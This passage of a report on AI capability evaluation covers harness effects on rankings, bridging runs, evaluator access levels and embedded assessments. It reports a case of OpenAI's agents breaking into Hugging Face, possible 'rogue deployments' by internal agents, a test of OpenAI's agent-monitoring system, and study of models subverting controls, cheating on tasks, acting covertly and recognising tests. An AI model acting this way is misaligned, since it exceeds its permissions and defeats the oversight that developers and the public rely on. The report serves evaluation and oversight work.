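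Ndzomga ranked agents, meaning particular pairs of model and harness, so his result doesn't show that models keep their order when they all move to another harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, partly with the same public results. They estimated how well two harnesses agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Estimates for nine benchmarks ranged from 0.15 on a web navigation test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce research results.

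The two findings are compatible. Hardy and colleagues also found that the benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and harness very reliably (0.94 to 0.99). Their estimates for models are much less certain, because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses and many combinations were missing. The 95% interval around the lowest estimate runs from almost zero to 0.58.

Their analysis shows that more tasks often don't help, because they leave the mismatches between models and harnesses in place. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark would be:

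reliability = M / (M + I/h)

M is the variance among models that persists across harnesses, I is the variance from how well particular models suit particular harnesses, and h is the number of harnesses tested. If M and I are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four, however many tasks are added. On the nine benchmarks, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

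Successive releases often have similar ability, which makes M small and their order less reliable. Hardy and colleagues found that, even after combining all nine benchmarks, the probability that one model was truly ahead of the other was close to 50% for many neighbouring models.

An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually add a second harness before adding more tasks. To make room for it, the evaluator could follow Ndzomga's suggestion to run only tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the rankings. For bridging runs, evaluators would need to use the same selection for all four scores and report the results separately from the full benchmark, because leaving out tasks that every model passes or fails makes differences look larger. The selection can also go out of date after a big jump in ability,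 when the new model may solve nearly all the selected tasks.

### Published evaluations as a baseline

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit suggests that an evaluator without an old score of their own will rarely be able to get one from a published paper. The September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, including 4,766 whose full text they could analyse. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

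The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and that gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the index.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when the tests took place. For these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Assuming a 365-day delay for the undated papers gives a similar overall figure, 3.83. The undated tests may therefore be older than the main estimate assumes, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models.

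A lag of this kind can make progress look sudden. If the latest paper on a task tested a model from two generations ago, the difference between its result and a new release's includes everything that changed in between. Evaluators also can't reproduce the old conditions if the paper doesn't describe them. Only 5.6% of the full-text papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to them. Of the 3,052 papers that the audit could check for every applicable setting, 36 reported them all. These are mostly academic papers, and specialist evaluators such as METR usually report more.

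### When bridging runs are impossible

A score needed for a comparison can be missing because the developer has withdrawn the old model or the evaluator has lost the old harness. The comparison may still be possible if the evaluator can put limits on the missing score. In the worked example, suppose the old model was withdrawn before anyone ran it in the new harness. The evaluator can still run the new model in the old harness and measure the 8-point gain there, but the gain in the new harness depends on what the old model would have scored in it.

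With the new harness, the old model would have scored between 40% and 62%, assuming the harness would not have lowered its score or raised it by more than the 22 points it added for the new model. That puts the new model's gain between 8 and 30 points, a range that includes the true figure of 18. Either assumption can be wrong, because harnesses sometimes lower a model's score, and Hu and colleagues found that an elaborate harness helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than it helped a stronger model.

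If the old harness is also unavailable, the evaluator has only the 40% and the 70%, and must estimate the harness's effect from other models. On safety benchmarks, Gringras found that the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across harnesses averaged 6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 for DeepSeek V3.2. The largest effect Starace measured on GAIA was also 28 points. If the new harness could have raised the old model's score by 0 to 28 points, the new model's gain is between 2 and 30 points. The evaluator could say that the model had probably improved, but could say little about how much.

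One can put similar limits on METR's older estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 had a horizon of 75 minutes in the old version of METR's tests and got no new estimate in January. The horizons of the five 2025 models in the first METR table rose by between 7% and 55%. If Sonnet 4's horizon rose by a percentage in that range, it would now be between 80 and 116 minutes.

We can sometimes limit how much a testing difference could change a score without making assumptions about the models. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. This omission can change a model's score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if the model solved all the other tasks and none of those 16.

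Another solution is to compare only results from matching conditions. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified at the same time, and scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models and removed results from earlier versions from its default chart. METR also keeps its two versions of time horizons separate. This leaves out some of the history but prevents readers from mistaking an upgrade in testing for progress between models.

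Evaluators should decline to rank two models when the range of possible gains includes zero, or when the order changes between equally suitable harnesses. They can still publish the individual scores, which may be enough to show that a model has passed a safety threshold. METR warns on its page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so evaluators can't confidently rank two models above that level by horizon. In early September 2026, the page also listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as having no estimate. METR says it publishes only estimates it can stand behind, but also that it has limited capacity, so a missing estimate doesn't show that a test went wrong.

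### Signs of a testing artefact and signs of a real gain

An evaluator often has to judge a jump before all the bridging runs are finished. If the new model beats its predecessor in a harness built for the predecessor, it has very probably improved, but a loss there is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

| What to check | Suggests a testing artefact | Suggests a real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old model under the new conditions | Its score rises by about as much as the reported jump | Its score hardly changes |
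| Tasks behind the jump | Mostly tasks with new instructions, scoring or environments | Also unchanged tasks, and tasks that nobody used to develop the harness |
| Old model's failures on those tasks | Broken tools, cut-off replies or exhausted budgets | Wrong reasoning with plenty of budget left |
| Scoring and calculation | The jump depends on one choice, as with the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol | The jump survives other reasonable choices |
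| Other evaluators | Only the team that changed its methods sees it | Teams with different harnesses see it too |

When METR recalculated its results without publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. The model could have seen solutions during training, but such a pattern can also have an innocent explanation. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. The success rate on one of these tasks rose from 0% to 100%.

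Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that a few tasks had a large effect on the estimate. All five RE-Bench tasks in METR's set are public, so leaving out the public tasks also removes that whole benchmark. Testing both models on new, private tasks of the same kind would help show whether Opus 4.6 had memorised solutions or was better at that kind of work.

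## Arranging access that makes releases comparable

A bridging run needs an old model that still works, and thorough elicitation of a new model can take weeks. Developers control access to the old model and the time allowed for testing the new one, so evaluators have to settle the terms before testing starts. Evaluators can ask for 20 business days, the figure given in two published standards.

### The 20-business-day standards

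The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, read its Appendix 3.4 as saying that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. They presume this covers loss of control and elicitation work. Elsewhere they call the 20 days a minimum requirement for signatories. The difference matters in a negotiation because a company could use the words "appropriate for most" to argue that a minor update needs less time.

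AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Several evaluators have adopted it and answer its questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In practice it works partly as a disclosure rule, since an evaluator who gets much less time can say so and still publish.

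For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access and cut the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four. It had received six weekdays of access to GPT-5.5 that April. Only the tests that SecureBio ran on both models can support a comparison, so reducing the scope also limits what later readers can compare.

Of the recorded windows, METR's 17 weekdays with GPT-5 come closest to the standard. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Fourteen days contain ten weekdays, so even an evaluator who started testing on the day of the notice would have only half the standard time.

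The two sides also have to agree when the testing period starts, since a late bug notice can leave only a few usable days, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Evaluators would ideally have 20 business days after receiving a working checkpoint that the developer intends to release. Developers may not have one that early, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change substantially over 20 business days. A workable compromise is to start on an early checkpoint and use the last few days to repeat a sample of tasks on the final one.

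NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluation or specified how extensive it should be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. NPR's statement would also cover the AI laws of California and Illinois, though anyone relying on either law should check the statute.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on assessing their safety practices. NPR's account of the pledge does not mention testing time, and a company could keep the pledge without letting anyone test two models in the same way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for its later agreements with evaluators.

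### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each adding to the one before, so that evaluators and companies can say what they mean by "appropriate" access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it and read its reasoning, including training checkpoints and a version without harmlessness training, with filters off | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
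| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, change how it samples text, see log-probabilities | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal states, train it towards an objective of their own | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of datasets, design of the developer's harness | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

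The paper matches these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is the researchers' own interpretation, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. The time they give for AL1 is not common practice, since they also report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They think companies could offer AL2 today.

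Deeper access can save some time. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to write a given token. If a model gives the dangerous answer to a one-word question 3% of the time, an evaluator needs about 290 attempts to measure that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, but can read it directly from the log-probabilities. Log-probabilities help much less with a long agent task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the tools return. Deeper access may also provide more information than an evaluator with only a week has time to read.

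The suggested uses make scores harder to compare across releases. If a minor update gets AL1 and the next, much stronger model gets AL2, evaluators can fine-tune only the stronger one, and part of its higher score will come from the fine-tuning. Evaluators can avoid this by running the same AL1 tests on every release and reporting separately what the deeper access added.

Charnock and colleagues also argue for stable access, meaning that evaluators can still use a model after newer versions replace it. They want this so that others can replicate results, and it would also make bridging runs possible. But none of the three access levels includes it, so a developer could grant AL3 for every release and still leave evaluators unable to retest the previous one.

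### Beyond a single test before launch

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because developers often use a model internally long before they release it. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, for risks from misalignment, periodic assessments of whole companies are much more promising than assessments of one model at launch. METR still assesses individual models at launch too.

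METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first periodic assessment and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In other arrangements, embedded evaluators work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI in the summer, CNA reported. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-level access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

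On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's side, and the blog thezvi quotes the terms of all four agreements at length.

| Arrangement | People | Length | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Not stated | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Companies couldn't block the report, but could redact their own information or withdraw silently | METR |
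| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One from each | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions | CNA |
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Not stated | No prior approval; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR may comment on | CNA; UA.News |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, and Apollo may explain the effect | Apollo Research; thezvi |
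| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally | thezvi |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Goodfire will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | thezvi |

The Frontier Risk Report makes it easier to compare time periods than releases. METR tested the strongest internal models that four companies shared, with full reasoning, and tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. Testing on a fixed date means the evaluators don't have to work to the launch schedule. But the report's main result is a judgement that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but not highly robust ones. Because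 that judgement covers all four companies together, a second report could reach a more worrying one without showing which release made the difference.

METR also used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges. If it repeats the benchmarks in the next round and includes the models from this one, readers will be able to compare the models properly. One of the companies might still be missing, since any participant can withdraw.

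The METR and Redwood pilot would do little to make the next model release comparable with the last. It tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents rather than a model's capability. The evaluators found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Recording that date is good practice for any later comparison, but OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public only a summary, so another team would struggle to repeat the work.

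**METR's access at Anthropic** could help much more with comparing releases. The team has office space, company laptops and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. If those tools include earlier models, METR can run an old and a new model side by side without waiting for a launch. However, the reported terms don't include a promise to keep old models running, which would help comparisons more than office space does.

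METR is also the only evaluator in the top one of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a lowest-tier evaluator found that a new model was much more dangerous than the last, Anthropic could keep the comparison private.

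**Apollo's agreement with OpenAI** looks like the most useful of the four for comparing releases. Its first stage includes public models, unreleased models and training checkpoints, so the same Apollo staff can run the same tests on several generations within four months. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. But OpenAI selects the models, so the comparison depends on whether it includes the previous release.

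METR's agreement with OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. METR can sample checkpoints from different points in the run. If it tested them all in one harness, almost nothing but the amount of training would differ between measurements, so the results would show whether a behaviour grew during training. They would show how the next model compares only if METR got the same access to the next run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

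**Transluce** will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. This could help readers comparing two system cards tell whether a lower rate of misbehaviour came from the model or from a weaker test. However, the ban on publishing results about internal models limits what readers will learn. **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and this work contributes least to public comparisons.

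Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to pre-approved staff. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

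Limits on talking to engineers can also keep an evaluator from getting useful elicitation advice. Apollo can't publish what it learns in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can use a tip about tool formats immediately. It can also say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

### What more time fixes

A longer testing window can improve each score but make the comparison between releases less reliable. In an invented example, the evaluator had five days with the old model.

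| Testing time | Old model | New model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available elicitation | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| 5 days each | 40% | 47% | 7 points |
| 5 days for the old, 20 for the new | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 20 days each | 53% | 60% | 7 points |

The third row shows what happens when evaluators get a longer testing window for the new model but don't retest the old one. They should still take the extra time, because 60% is a much better guide than 47% to what the new model can do. But they need to retest the old model with the longer window before they describe the difference as progress.

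With more time on the new model, evaluators can finish fixing spurious failures, raise a token cap that turned out too low, repeat runs after an outage and write scheming scenarios that the model treats as real. They still can't retest an old model that the developer has withdrawn. The public version is often a poor substitute, because the evaluators may have originally tested a version that rarely refused and showed its full reasoning.

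The evaluator is mostly responsible for keeping the harness stable. The evaluator can archive the code, prompts and tasks for each test, but needs the developer's help when the connection to the model changes. Old software may not run with the new connection, or may lose a feature such as preserved reasoning without warning.

Staffing is another limit. Spending 20 business days instead of five on each of ten releases a year would take a team 200 days, most of a working year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR, at least, may be shorter of experienced people than of money.

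According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Embedded teams may face the same problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in comments collected by Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. That is a fair objection to treating METR's presence at Anthropic as an audit of the whole company, but six people could still run one fixed set of tests on each new model.

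An evaluator who wants comparable releases could therefore ask for the following:

- The previous model alongside the new one, in the same kind of version, with the same visibility of reasoning and the same filters off.
- A commitment to keep both available until after the next release.
- Twenty business days from a working checkpoint, with extra days for outages and replaced checkpoints.
- A usage cap high enough for both sets of runs.
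- Advance notice of changes to the connection, and the same elicitation advice for both models.
- The right to publish the testing conditions, even where the developer redacts a result.

An evaluator who can't get all of this should probably accept fewer days with the new model rather than lose access to the old one. Even two days with both models is enough for a small bridging run.

### Secrecy, delay and dependence

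Developers have reasons to resist some of these requests. Charnock and colleagues explain that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that details of how evaluators bypassed a safety filter would help attackers if they leaked. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. People inside the companies share this worry, according to a Reuters report relayed by CNA. Evaluators can also be targets of attacks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

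Most of these risks have practical remedies. Evaluators can query a model without its weights leaving the developer's servers, use accounts that expire, and read sensitive documents on site. METR and Redwood worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Retaining an old model for tests adds little to the risk of leaks, since the evaluators have already seen it, but the developer has to keep it running and secure.

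Longer tests can also delay a release and take up developer staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest having a single contact person for each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Testing the old model needn't add to the delay, because evaluators can do much of it before the new one arrives.

Fixing problems can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish their findings. This is reasonable for a security flaw, but a fix may change how a model behaves in tests, so assessors should report whether each score comes from before or after it.

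Evaluators negotiate access from a weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. METR says its access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, although it takes no other payment from them. Accenture, a consulting firm that became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

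METR is unusually open about how the need for good relationships with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. That need was one reason it let companies withdraw silently, and it pushed back on redactions only when it had a strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator in this position might hesitate to publish an unflattering comparison between two releases.

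Voluntary access can also end between releases, as it did for the UK AI Security Institute before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1. Agreements that cover several releases would protect a series of scores better than negotiating access for each one. They would also stop a developer from offering better terms only for the models it expects to do well.

### A reporting table for each release

Evaluators can report whatever access they get in a form the next team can use. The invented example below has a column for retesting the old model. The scores from the two launches differ by 17 points, but the retest shows 9 of those points came from better testing. Counting cheating as success would raise the remaining gain from 8 points to 15, so the table gives both scores. The rate of covert actions hardly changed, but the new model showed signs of recognising the test much more often, which makes its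 rate harder to interpret.

| What to report | Old model at its launch | Old model, retested | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access window | 10 business days | 20 business days, alongside the new model | 20 business days |
| Working time | 7 days | 17 days, shared | 17 days, shared |
| Staff effort | 21 person-days | 15 person-days | 36 person-days |
| Version tested | Early checkpoint, refusals reduced | Same checkpoint | Final checkpoint, refusals reduced |
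| Reasoning | Summaries only | Full text | Full text |
| Advice from the developer | None | Setup guide | Setup guide |
| Harness | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 |
| Tasks and attempts | 150 tasks, 6 attempts each | Same | Same |
| Token budget per attempt | 8 million | 32 million | 32 million |
| Failures that hit the budget | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Revisions of the harness or prompts | 2 | 4 | 5 |
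| Major failure types left unfixed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with cheating as failure | 41% | 50% | 58% |
| Score with cheating as success | 42% | 51% | 66% |
| Covert actions, ordinary prompt | 6 of 500 runs | 5 of 500 runs | 6 of 500 runs |
| Signs of test awareness in those runs | 9% | 10% | 24% |
| Developer's control over the report | Could block it | Could redact; evaluator may say where | Could redact; evaluator may say where |
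| Available for the next comparison | No commitment | Until after the next release | Until after the next release |
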